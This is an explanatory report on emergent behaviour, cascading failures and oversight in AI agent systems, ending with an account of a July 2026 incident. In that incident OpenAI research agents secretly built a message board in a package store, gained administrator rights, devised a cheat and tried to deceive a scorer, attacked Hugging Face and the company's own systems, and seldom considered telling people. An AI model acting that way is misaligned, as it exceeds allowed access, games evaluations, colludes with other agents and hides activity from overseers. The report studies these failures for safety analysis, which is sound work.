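# Emergent behaviour, cascading failures and decision fatigue in AI agent systems

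## The parts of an AI agent system

An AI agent is a large language model (a program that produces text in reply to text) connected to software that lets it do things such as search a database, edit a file or place an order. Companies use agents for programming, customer service, document processing and purchasing, sometimes with several working on the same data. An agent system consists of the agents, their tools, the data they share and the people who supervise them. It can fail in ways that testing each agent separately will miss. Agents can produce behaviour together that none of them shows alone, an error in one can spread to the others, and the person who approves their actions can stop reading what the agents send.

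### The agent and its loop

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model produces text. The harness is the software that turns this text into an action and feeds the outcome back to the model as new input. The scaffold adds particular tools, a memory, or access to outside services. Together they run a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts, observes what happened, and repeats. Reid and colleagues use "plan" for output that would look like planning if it came from a person, so the word doesn't imply that the agent thinks.

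A tool is any function that the harness will run at the model's request, such as a web search, a command or a payment. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, gives an example of the loop. If a user asks the agent to fix failing tests, it might run the tests, read the error message, search for the relevant files, read them, edit the code and run the tests again. The agent chooses each step based on earlier results instead of following a sequence written beforehand.

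Anthropic's *Building effective agents* draws the same distinction between an agent and a workflow. In a workflow, a programmer fixes the path and the model fills in the steps, whereas in an agent the model chooses the path as it goes. Someone approving a workflow can check its steps before it runs, but nobody can list in advance everything a broadly scoped agent might do. Reid and colleagues report that many agent systems never get past the experimental stage for this reason.

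Two limits of the loop matter later in this report. First, the model can only work from a limited amount of text, called its context window, and when that fills up, some of the text has to be removed or condensed. Claude Code compresses the older conversation into a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the session may get lost. Second, the loop depends on feedback from the environment. Software suits agents because a test fails within seconds of a bad edit. Reid and colleagues contrast this with long-range planning, where no quick check exists and early errors compound over every later step. Purchasing looks more like long-range planning, since a wrong forecast can take weeks to show.

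### How agents connect

The simplest arrangement is a chain, in which one agent's output becomes the next agent's input. Programmers can add a check between agents, using ordinary code to stop the process if the output looks wrong.

Another common arrangement has an orchestrator, an agent that receives the whole task, breaks it into parts and delegates them to sub-agents. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts and gives work to. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that sub-agents generally cannot see the full task, so if the orchestrator divides it badly, all their work will build on that mistake. The orchestrator also sees little of the sub-agents' work. In Claude Code, for example, a sub-agent works in its own context window, normally starts without the earlier conversation, and returns only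 a summary. This saves space in the main agent's context window, but the main agent never sees the steps behind the answer.

Agents can also work as peers, with none in charge. They may all work on one problem and exchange messages constantly, like a panel diagnosing a breakdown. Or each may have its own ongoing job, such as finance or personnel, and contact the others only when their work overlaps.

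The firms that Reid and colleagues consulted for their 2026 report had plenty of agents but rarely connected them on purpose. Coding tools were the main exception, because they start sub-agents to work on parts of a task in parallel. In some customer-facing systems, one agent routed a query to a specialist agent, often with only one of them active at a time. The report drew on conversations with selected firms, including marketplaces, insurers and startups, so "rarely" is an informed impression rather than a measured rate. Agents that nobody meant to connect also interacted through the documents, calendars and code they were all editing.

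### Handoffs, shared state and permissions

A handoff is the passing of work or information from one agent to another, either as free text or as a form with fixed fields. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in an accurate sentence that omits the departure city and the class of travel. The booking agent makes its usual assumption that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. With a form, the empty fields for airport and cabin would have stopped the booking until someone filled them in, though a form can't catch a wrong value in a filled field.

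Agents also affect one another without messages, through shared state. Shared state is anything that several agents can read or change, such as files, memory, login credentials or a stock database. If one agent changes a number in a shared table, every agent that later reads the table works from the new number, but a log of messages between agents won't include the change. Mistakes in shared state can also persist. Claude Code, for example, saves notes for itself and loads them at the start of later sessions, so a false note could remain in use after the conversation that produced it.

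Permissions determine what an agent may do and which resources it may act on. In Claude Code, a user can allow some commands in advance, require Claude Code to ask before running others, and forbid others. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, forbidden commands stay blocked even in the mode that bypasses permission checks. Delegation makes permissions harder to enforce. An agent that lacks a permission can ask another agent that has it, and the second may comply because the request looks like a normal instruction. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, which predates language models. Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing authority at each delegation, so that a sub-agent has only the permissions its own task needs, and checking permissions again at every privileged action. Existing products do not always narrow authority. Anthropic warns developers that sub-agents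 in its software inherit the parent agent's mode when the parent runs with automatic approval of edits, approval by a classifier, or no checks.

### Where people stand

Escalation means sending an agent's proposed action to a person for a decision. The strictest version escalates nearly every action that changes something. For example, Claude Code's Manual mode, formerly the default, asks before each file edit and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that these constant requests prevent a user from starting a large task and walking away.

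A user can instead approve a plan. The agent investigates, writes down what it intends to do, and changes no source files until the user agrees. This is quicker because one decision covers many actions, but the agent may encounter something the plan left out.

In a still less direct form of oversight, a person watches for alerts while the agents work. Software flags an odd output or an unusually large transaction, and the supervisor steps in. Alerts help only if the supervisor has the power to act on them, so Reid and colleagues want reviewers to be able to stop an agent, pause a workflow, revoke access to a tool or undo an action.

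The person can instead review the work afterwards by reading the finished result or the trace, which is the recorded sequence of an agent's inputs, tool calls and observations. Whether a later review is enough depends on what the system can undo. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it and can restore the old version. It cannot do the same for a remote database or a deployed service, and Anthropic relies on the permission settings to control those changes.

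Agent systems have been moving away from asking users to approve each action. In Claude Code's Auto mode, a classifier model makes the first check on most actions and blocks those it judges risky without asking the user. Anthropic first made this mode the default on its individual and team subscriptions, while large business customers still had to switch it on (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Newer versions start in Auto mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor. The user can still interrupt at any moment.

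### Who governs the agents

A single organisation could own all the parts described so far. Reid and colleagues sort agent systems into three tiers by how much governance the agents share, judged by the pair that shares the least.

Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. It can read all the logs, change any permission and switch off the whole system. It trusts an agent because it knows where the agent came from.

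Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment with rules they negotiate among themselves or accept from a marketplace operator. Each organisation controls its own agents and normally cannot inspect anyone else's. This can cause misunderstandings, since two companies can both have a field labelled "deadline" and mean different things by it. Mistakes are also harder to reverse, because once an agent has made a binding commitment to another company, its owner needs that company's cooperation or legal help to get out of it.

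Open environments have no shared rules. An agent on the public internet may not know who operates the agent it is dealing with, or even whether it is dealing with an agent. Reid and colleagues advise treating every counterparty as potentially hostile, however cooperative it seems. Some infrastructure for this setting already exists. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets some cardholders authorise an agent to make purchases and shows the merchant that an agent made them.

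Other parties' decisions also seem able to move an organisation into a tier. Reid and colleagues say that an organisation enters a tier through its own deployment decisions, but their own warning shows how it can happen otherwise. A company may build a system to deal with human suppliers, and a supplier may then start using an agent on its side of the conversation. The company's system now includes an agent that the company does not control, even though the company has changed nothing.

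### One order through a purchasing system

This section uses an invented company to make the parts of an agent system easier to keep track of. The company makes garden pumps and buys one electric motor for each pump from an outside supplier. The example adapts a supply-chain example from a 2025 report by Reid and colleagues, with fewer agents and a person added.

Three agents work in a chain. The forecasting agent reads sales reports and predicts next month's demand. The planning agent compares the forecast with the stock table and works out what to buy. Its instructions are to keep the factory from running short. The ordering agent looks for the best price and holds the logins for the suppliers' websites. It may place orders of up to $10,000 by itself and must refer larger ones to the purchasing manager.

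On Monday morning the forecasting agent predicts sales of 1,200 pumps and writes the number into a shared file, where the planning agent reads it. The stock table shows 300 motors in the storeroom, and the company wants 100 left at the end of the month, so the planning agent calculates that the company needs to buy 1,200 + 100 − 300 = 1,000 motors. It sends this figure to the ordering agent on a form with fields for part number, quantity and delivery date.

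The ordering agent finds a supplier selling motors at $40 each. The $40,000 total is well over the agent's limit, so the harness pauses it and puts a request on the manager's screen. She sees the supplier, the quantity, the price, the delivery date and a one-line explanation, "Stock below forecast demand." The sales report behind the forecast is two clicks away. She approves the request. The ordering agent sends the order, the supplier confirms, and the agent adds 1,000 motors to the stock table as "on the way", where the planning agent will read them next Monday. No software can cancel the order after this point, so if it was wrong, someone has to phone the supplier.

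All three agents belong to the company, so this is singular governance, at least until the supplier replaces its sales clerk with an agent.

Suppose the ordering agent holds requests back to get a bulk discount, and the planning agent responds to the missing motors by asking for more. The storeroom could then swing between empty and overfull, which would be emergent behaviour because neither agent was built to cause it. If the forecasting agent instead writes 12,000 rather than 1,200, the planning agent will ask for 11,800 motors and the ordering agent will prepare an order for $472,000. This is a cascading failure, since one agent's error spreads through the others. If that order is the manager's sixtieth request of the day and she approves it with hardly a glance, decision fatigue is one possible explanation, though researchers dispute whether, and how much, making many decisions wears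 people down.

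## What emergent behaviour means

Emergent behaviour arises from the interaction of a system's parts, and no part shows it alone. The pump company's swinging storeroom is one example. The idea is older than AI agents. The physicist Philip Anderson gave a well-known version in his 1972 *Science* essay "More Is Different". He accepted that everything in nature obeys the same basic laws, but argued that knowing those laws is not enough to work out everything else, because large collections of particles have properties that need their own concepts and research.

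The philosopher Mark Bedau proposed a more exact notion, weak emergence, in 1997. A system's behaviour is weakly emergent if it follows entirely from the parts, their rules and the starting conditions, but can be derived only by simulating the system step by step. A standard example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off depending on their neighbours. Its rules fit in a few lines, but in general you have to run a pattern to find out what it will do.

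Some definitions go further. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines emergent behaviour as behaviour that arises through the interaction of components and that nobody can deduce or explain from the behaviour of the single components. That wording can mislead, because people can often explain such behaviour well by looking at the interaction.

### Two pricing programs

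The biologist Michael Eisen gives a simple example without AI in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. A member of his laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Amazon listed used copies from $35.54 and two new copies for more than $1.7 million each. The Register (2011) covered the story that April.

The two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, evidently let software set their prices. Once a day, profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Each full round therefore multiplied the prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684, an increase of just under 27%.

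Eisen's figures fit these rules closely. The first price he recorded for profnath was $1,730,045.91, and applying the two rules in turn from there gives the following prices.

| | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $1,730,046 | $2,198,177 |
| After one round | $2,194,440 | $2,788,232 |
| After two rounds | $2,783,492 | $3,536,674 |

The day after the first sighting, Eisen found both copies priced at nearly $2.8 million, less than $5,000 apart. By that evening bordeebook was asking $3,536,675.57, within two dollars of the calculated price. Continuing the calculation for eight more rounds gives about $23.7 million, and the actual price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed it down to $134.97.

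Neither rule can keep raising the price on its own. If one seller's price stayed at $100, the other's program would set its price once and leave it there, at $99.83 for profnath or $127.06 for bordeebook. The price climbs because each program's output is the other's input and the product of the two factors is greater than 1. If bordeebook had added only 0.1%, the product would have been about 0.9993, and both prices would have fallen slowly towards zero.

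Each rule also made some commercial sense. The profnath program kept its copy slightly cheaper than the competing one. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book and meant to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, so it had to charge more than profnath.

The spiral is emergent in the broader sense, since it comes from the interaction between the programs and neither shows it alone. It is not weakly emergent, because its course can be calculated without simulation. After n rounds the price is the starting price times 1.2684ⁿ, so anyone who knows both factors can calculate the price after the hundredth round without simulating the first ninety-nine. The behaviour of agents built on language models can rarely be calculated this way, because no simple multiplier describes how a model responds to a page of text.

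### Other things people call emergent

Researchers also apply the word to single models. An "emergent ability" is a skill that small language models lack and larger ones have, such as arithmetic with long numbers. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, point out that a jump in ability between model sizes can be an artifact of the scoring. If a test gives credit only when every digit is right, for example, steady improvement can look like a sudden leap. Some researchers reserve "emergent" for properties that a model did not learn from its training data. *Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* (2023) found no evidence that models had such properties.

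"Emergent misalignment" is an effect of training. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) a model on examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. An agent system containing that model could be dangerous, but the model shows the behaviour on its own.

Two other cases can look like emergence to an outside observer. If twenty sub-agents start work at the same moment because a developer set the orchestrator to start them together, their coordination is programmed. If a hundred copies of one model, running separately, all pick the same supplier, the supplier gets a rush of orders even though no agent has influenced another.

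### Agents that settle on a convention

Language models can produce group behaviour that testing one agent alone doesn't reveal, as Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli found in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025). They used the naming game, which Baronchelli and other colleagues had already run with people. The game has 24 agents, all built on the same model. In each encounter, the software picks two agents at random, and each chooses a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt contains its last five encounters and an instruction to maximise its own points, with no mention of a group.

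The whole group settled on one letter with each of the four models tested. With three of the models, this happened within 15 rounds, where a round is as many encounters as there are agents. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

Groups settled on some letters far more often than others, although every letter works equally well. Sometimes the model's own preference explained this. When agents could use the entire alphabet, they overwhelmingly chose "A" before they had any memory, and the groups then settled on "A". But with the ten-letter list, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 showed no significant preference on their first choice, and their groups still favoured certain letters. The samples were small, with 27 groups for Claude and 20 for Llama 2.

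To find the source of the bias, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to two letters, Q and M, and looked at each step. A Llama 3.1 agent with no memory chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with random choice. At the second encounter it chose M 48.7% of the time, averaged over the four possible histories. At the third, the share rose to 56.3%.

The tilt towards M came from how the model responded to mixed histories. An agent that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, chose M next 84.8% of the time. When the letters in that history were swapped, an even-handed agent would have chosen Q equally often, but the model chose it only 45.1% of the time. Once M had a small lead, agents met it more often, succeeded with it more often and repeated it.

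The single model therefore had the bias, but showed it only in response to histories that come from playing with others. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, used this to study much larger groups. They recorded how one agent responds to every possible memory and then simulated populations from those records. The simulations agreed closely with direct runs of the models. This is close to what Bedau described, because the group's behaviour can be worked out from its parts by running the steps.

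Across four models and eleven pairs of words, interaction between agents could strengthen a model's initial preference, create one where there was none, or reverse it. For example, single Llama agents favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Larger groups were also more predictable. Among GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 62.6% to 100% as the groups grew. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

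A small minority can also overturn an established convention. Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always played the other letter and counted how many it took to convert the rest. The smallest share needed was 2% for Llama 3, or one agent in a population of 48, but it could be as high as 67% for Llama 2.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected in 2025 that the models may have recognised a coordination game from their training data and reproduced its known outcome. They also thought it trivial that an agent would repeat a letter that had just worked. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that the models didn't seem to recognise that they were in a group. When asked, every model they tested interpreted the prompt as a game against one opponent. Agents that simply kept the first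 letter that worked would also have prevented group-wide agreement, because different pairs start with different letters.

The reply is more convincing about bias than about agreement. Knowing to repeat a winning move probably does help a group agree, wherever the models learned it, but recognising the game gives an agent no reason to prefer M to Q.

Later work has extended the experiment. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) shows 24 GPT-4o agents settling on one label and examines whether such agreement reflects reasoning, systematic bias or chance. In the original game any agent could meet any other, and other researchers have changed this. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) puts 16 agents in networks where each plays only with three neighbours. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) runs each population for up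 to 100,000 rounds and categorises separately those that still haven't agreed. In all these games any shared label will do, so the agents can't agree on a wrong answer and the results don't measure false consensus.

### Measuring coordination

Many tasks require agents to do different things, which makes it harder to tell a coordinated group from agents that happen to be working at the same time. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) tried to measure the difference with a guessing game. Ten agents each name a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot see one another's guesses and don't know how many others there are. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

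Identical agents do badly at this. Suppose two agents' guesses have to add up to 51, but both agents always guess the same number. If they both guess 25, the total is too low, and if they both guess 26, it is too high, so they can alternate between the two forever. To reach 51, they have to respond differently to the same feedback, for example with one guessing 25 and the other 26.

Riedl's measure identifies where the information about an outcome is located. In a smaller game, for example, two agents each guess low or high at random, and the group hits its target only when the guesses differ.

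| Agent A | Agent B | Result |
|---|---|---|
| low | low | miss |
| low | high | hit |
| high | low | hit |
| high | high | miss |

Someone who sees only A's guess still has a 50% chance of predicting the result, and the same goes for B's guess. Someone who sees both guesses knows the result for certain. Information theory measures the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question as one bit. Here each agent alone carries zero bits about the result and the pair carries one, and information that exists only in the combination is called synergistic. If B always copied A and the question were whether A guessed high, either guess would answer it, and the bit would be redundant. If B guessed at random and only A's guess mattered, the bit would be unique to A. In general,

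information in both agents together = unique to A + unique to B + redundant + synergistic.

The data don't determine all four quantities, so researchers have to add a rule for one of them. A common rule sets the redundant part equal to the smaller of the amounts of information that A and B each carry alone. In the table both amounts are zero, so nothing is redundant or unique and the whole bit is synergistic.

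Riedl applied this to behaviour over time. His pairwise test measures how well two agents' current guesses together predict the pair's next guesses, beyond what either guess predicts alone. His group-error test measures how well the gap between the group's total and the target predicts the next gap, then subtracts what each agent's guess predicts about that next gap. Information that all ten agents share is subtracted ten times, so a well-coordinated group can score below zero. Short records also show some synergy by chance, so Riedl compared each score with scores from shuffled data.

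He ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the first, the agents got only the rules and advice to guess the midpoint of the remaining range. In the second, each agent also had a persona, such as an engineer who likes classical music. In the third, the agents had personas and were told to think about what the others might do.

The results are suggestive but uneven. About 32% of groups showed significant synergy on the pairwise test, but only about 3.5% did on the group-error test, fewer than the 5% expected by chance at the usual threshold. When Riedl combined all the groups into one test, the result was highly significant (p < 10⁻¹⁶). The combined evidence must therefore come from small effects in the same direction across many groups.

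Riedl also ran a stricter version of the pairwise test, which sorted the guesses into three levels instead of two and subtracted the behaviour of simple programs that follow the feedback without coordinating. Only the groups told to think about others still showed synergy (p = 0.025). Much of the apparent synergy in the other groups may have been the back-and-forth that similar strategies produce. The three conditions did not differ significantly in how often groups hit the target. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups did better when they had both.

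Trials with other models revealed a failure that depends on the presence of other agents. Some Qwen3 agents reasoned in circles because 8 had been too low and 9 too high, and no whole number lies between them. This happened because other agents had changed their guesses in the meantime. Riedl reduced the problem by instructing agents to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering.

Riedl and Rosas now propose synergistic information as a general requirement for calling a system's behaviour emergent. This gives critics a definite claim to test, but the multi-agent evidence cited is Riedl's own experiment, so the proposal is not an independent replication. They also acknowledge that the theory does not specify what counts as a part, which outcome to predict or how far ahead to look. A full calculation becomes unmanageable with six or more parts, so Riedl worked mostly with pairs and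 could have missed coordination among larger sets of agents.

### Why safe agents need not make a safe system

Reid and colleagues warn that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents." The argument for this has three premises.

1. A safety test shows that an agent behaves acceptably on the inputs in the test.
2. In a connected system, agents create inputs for one another, and some of these will differ from the inputs in the test.
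3. Some harms belong to the combined result, so they can occur even if each agent's action looks acceptable by itself.

Every agent can therefore pass its own test while the system still causes harm. The naming game supports the second premise, because the bias appeared only after agents had built up histories, which a test with an empty memory would never include. The pricing programs support the third, because undercutting a rival by 0.17% is harmless on its own, and so is a 27% margin on a book the seller has yet to buy.

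If we define a safe agent as one that never contributes to harm, whichever other agents it works with, then a system of safe agents is safe by definition, but nobody could test an agent for that kind of safety.

Designers can do more about the other premises. A handoff form that accepts only certain values limits the inputs that agents can create for each other. Some limits on individual agents also limit the whole system. Three agents that can each spend at most $10,000 a day can together spend at most $30,000. A ceiling of $200 on either seller's price would have stopped the spiral. But no similar limit on single agents would guarantee that a group's choice of letter is unbiased, because the bias is in how often the group reaches each outcome.

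The argument shows only that a system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. One example is enough to prove this, but it doesn't show how often real agent systems fail this way.

### Does "emergent" just mean "unforeseen"?

A sceptic might say that engineers call a behaviour emergent when they failed to predict it. If so, the word would describe the engineers' knowledge rather than the system.

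The pricing case suggests that emergent behaviour need not be surprising. After a few days, Eisen could predict each new price to about five digits, but it still took both programs to produce the spiral. If the forecasting agent at the pump company writes 12,000 instead of 1,200, the error may be unforeseen, but it isn't emergent because one agent made it alone.

The objection works against definitions on which nobody can deduce or explain emergent behaviour, because a better analyst might explain it later. It also has some force against weak emergence. Flint and colleagues derived equations that predict the outcome of the naming game in very large populations without simulating each encounter. A behaviour may therefore seem to need simulation only because nobody has yet found the mathematics to predict it. Comparing the parts with the whole avoids this difficulty, since the result doesn't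 depend on who is surprised.

Calling a failure emergent doesn't excuse it. Either bookseller could have prevented the spiral by setting a maximum price, without knowing anything about the other's program.

### Running the agents apart, then together

The definition suggests a practical test in which the agents run separately and then together, and the results are compared. At the pump company, an engineer could first run the planning agent for thirty simulated weeks, replacing the ordering agent with a simple script that places every order immediately. Next, the engineer runs the ordering agent while another script sends it steady requests. Finally, the engineer connects the two agents, keeping the same models, prompts and sales figures, and records the stock each week. Because language models' outputs vary from run to run, each arrangement needs many repetitions.

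| Apart | Together | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stock stays steady | Stock swings | The interaction causes the swing |
| Stock swings with one of the agents | Stock swings | That agent has a fault of its own |
| Stock swings equally with either agent | Stock swings no more than before | The agents share a flaw, and interaction adds little |

If the swing appears only in the joint runs, the engineer can replace one connection at a time with recorded messages. The swing should stop when the engineer replaces the connection that sustains it.

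The comparison will mislead if the separate runs are unrealistic. Llama 3.1 looked neutral for two encounters and became biased at the third, so testing it only with an empty memory would have made the bias seem to come entirely from the group. The joint runs also need a realistic number of agents, because a trial with four Llama agents would have missed the reversal that began at six. An investigator studying a past incident, such as the one in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents organised themselves, starts with records of the agents running together and has to rerun them separately to make the comparison.

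## The OpenAI agents that organised themselves in 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This happened during research and evaluation runs. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, so it ran them without the filters, standing instructions and automatic reviewer it uses in its commercial products.

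It is hard to say whether the agents' organisation was emergent. No programmer had given them their coordinators, rules and joint projects, but OpenAI had trained the main model to work with other agents, and some of that training took place while an earlier message board existed.

Most of the evidence comes from two reports published on 26 August, OpenAI's own and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research wrote METR's report after six days on OpenAI's premises.

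### From one note to an outage

The trouble began with tasks that agents could not do. On 8 May, during a training run, an agent was asked to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI ran for agents to install programs from. The attempt failed, but it left a file in the store.

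Four days later another agent was missing a protein database file. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note in the package store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents began finding such notes and writing their own. OpenAI had given all the agents the same login, so they could use the store as a shared message board without breaking into anything.

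By 26 May, agents had used the store to reach the internet, partly by using information from the board. An internal team noticed some of this around the same time. A month later, agents gained administrator rights over the store while working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves the exploit worked.

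On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual network scanning. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Late on 4 July, heavy agent activity made the store unavailable. Responders then found signs that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI took the store offline, blocked the weakness and switched to a fresh copy on 6 July, which erased the messages. Cyber evaluations resumed the next day.

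Neither OpenAI nor METR attributes the on-call staff's advice to fatigue. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice and doesn't say how many alerts the staff had handled or how long they had been on duty. METR's agreed scope did not include assessing how well OpenAI responded.

OpenAI says that responders identified the message board on 27 June, but that during the repairs in July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about it or why it mattered. It accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

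### The new board

When ExploitGym restarted, OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents. About 95% of those later involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

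On 8 July agents discovered that they could write messages in folder names in the new store. About five hours after a small message board appeared, an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 started the one that most of the others came to use. It had concluded that its task was impossible, noticed other agents using the store, and asked for ideas. Three hours later 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. PHASEONE10841 apparently missed its own part in this, and reasoned that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time.

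*Brief independent investigation* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had a cheat that let them calculate the flag for any ExploitGym task without exploiting anything. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the flag, so they spent the following days trying to deceive the scorer.

OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have passed just by submitting the calculated flag. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* treats this as more unsettling than the attack itself. It is also a case of false consensus, since hundreds of agents worked from the same wrong belief.

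The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. Agents were trying to learn how the scorer worked from records of other test runs stored there. On 11 July one agent extracted data from the company's servers, and others quickly followed. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in.

Agents often noted in their reasoning that this was outside their task. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

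By the end of 13 July the agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Hugging Face locked them out that day, but a large share had already stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's responders to agents attacking the company's own systems, and the responders began stopping the runs. The next day, OpenAI connected this activity to the Hugging Face attack.

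### Coordinators, vetoes and volunteers

About ten hours after the main board began, an agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 but a much larger budget. METR calls it PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI had part of the name removed. The founder handed its notes to PHASEONE[big], which began assigning work.

METR estimates that PHASEONE[big] sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. The share was closer to 20% on 9 July and about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators had become more active. Agents often passed parts of their assignments on to others. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big].

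In an ordinary agent system, a programmer decides which agent is the orchestrator. PHASEONE[big] got the role because it had the notes, a large budget and work to offer. It never controlled the whole board, since about nine in ten assignments came from other agents.

The agents also developed rules for shared resources. They used HOLD to tell others to leave something alone and VETO to block a proposal, and they called the agent in charge of a file or project its "owner". In one team, only agent B was supposed to change a certain shared file. When the file disappeared and B didn't respond, agent D announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file from its own copy. B later thanked it. Another agent found an email login and asked on the board whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset. A second agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the first agent complied.

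The rules didn't always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then went ahead when nobody answered. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing messages cryptographically, but at least one acted on a signature without checking it.

METR searched the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered telling a person, and none of them went on to do so. Some raised their concerns on the board instead, so other agents made decisions that would have gone to a human if the concerns had been escalated.

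Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group. An agent shuts down after submitting its answer, so it can't see what the scorer does next. Several therefore left a small program that would report to the board when the scorer ran. If the program malfunctioned, the agent could fail its task, and even a useful report would arrive too late to help that agent.

For experiments like these, PHASEONE[big] assigned recruiters to find agents with little budget left. Some recruiters applied pressure, telling one reluctant agent that its sacrifice would save hundreds of others. But the agent that first proposed the reporting programs deleted its own program a few minutes before submitting, because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the likely benefit.

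### What the group added

The reporting programs give the clearest evidence of emergence. Early on 11 July, one agent's program revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer, and later agents used this to improve their own programs. Learning about the scorer this way took at least two agents, one to submit an answer and another to read the report, because no agent, however capable, can read a message sent after it has shut down.

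METR lists other achievements that it thinks similar agents would probably not have managed alone, even in very long runs. They include modified versions of many of the programs that agents had to attack. This evidence is weaker because a single agent might have built these versions with enough time, and METR says their difficulty is hard to judge without more experiments.

By 13 July the agents still hadn't found a general way past the check they imagined. METR could not tell how much of their coordination helped and how much distracted them. That uncertainty matters when judging the group's ability, but emergent behaviour doesn't have to be useful, and the booksellers' price spiral, for example, helped neither seller.

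The spread of mailboxes shows a convention forming. On 9 July an agent created a folder for messages addressed to it, but no agent used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, because the top level of the board was overcrowded. Other agents then adopted the idea, and METR found one that looked inside an existing mailbox before copying the pattern.

Unlike a letter in the naming game, a mailbox made messages easier to find, so each agent had a practical reason to copy it.

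### What the model had already learned

Training had partly prepared the agents to build the July board. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate, and agents could use the earlier board during some of that training. Replacing the store erased the messages but not what the model had learned from them.

OpenAI trained the agents with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a reward. It uses this method to teach models to share work through an official collaboration tool. When it reviewed past training runs, it found rare cases in which agents communicated through improvised channels while the tool was switched off. Typically, an agent left a note in a shared system for its own use or as a test. Another agent found the note, inferred that others were present and began using the system to communicate, and training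 then reinforced this behaviour.

In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this experience probably made a message board a more obvious idea in July.

OpenAI also found that individual agents increasingly broke rules during one training run by probing systems outside their task, and sometimes earned a reward for doing so.

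Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin later analysed the scoring with two co-authors, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* (2026), which relays an article in Fortune. An agent that admitted failure received the same mark as one caught cheating, so trying to cheat carried no extra penalty. Knox thinks this was probably one cause of the behaviour. It would help explain why a single agent cheated, but it would not explain why hundreds organised.

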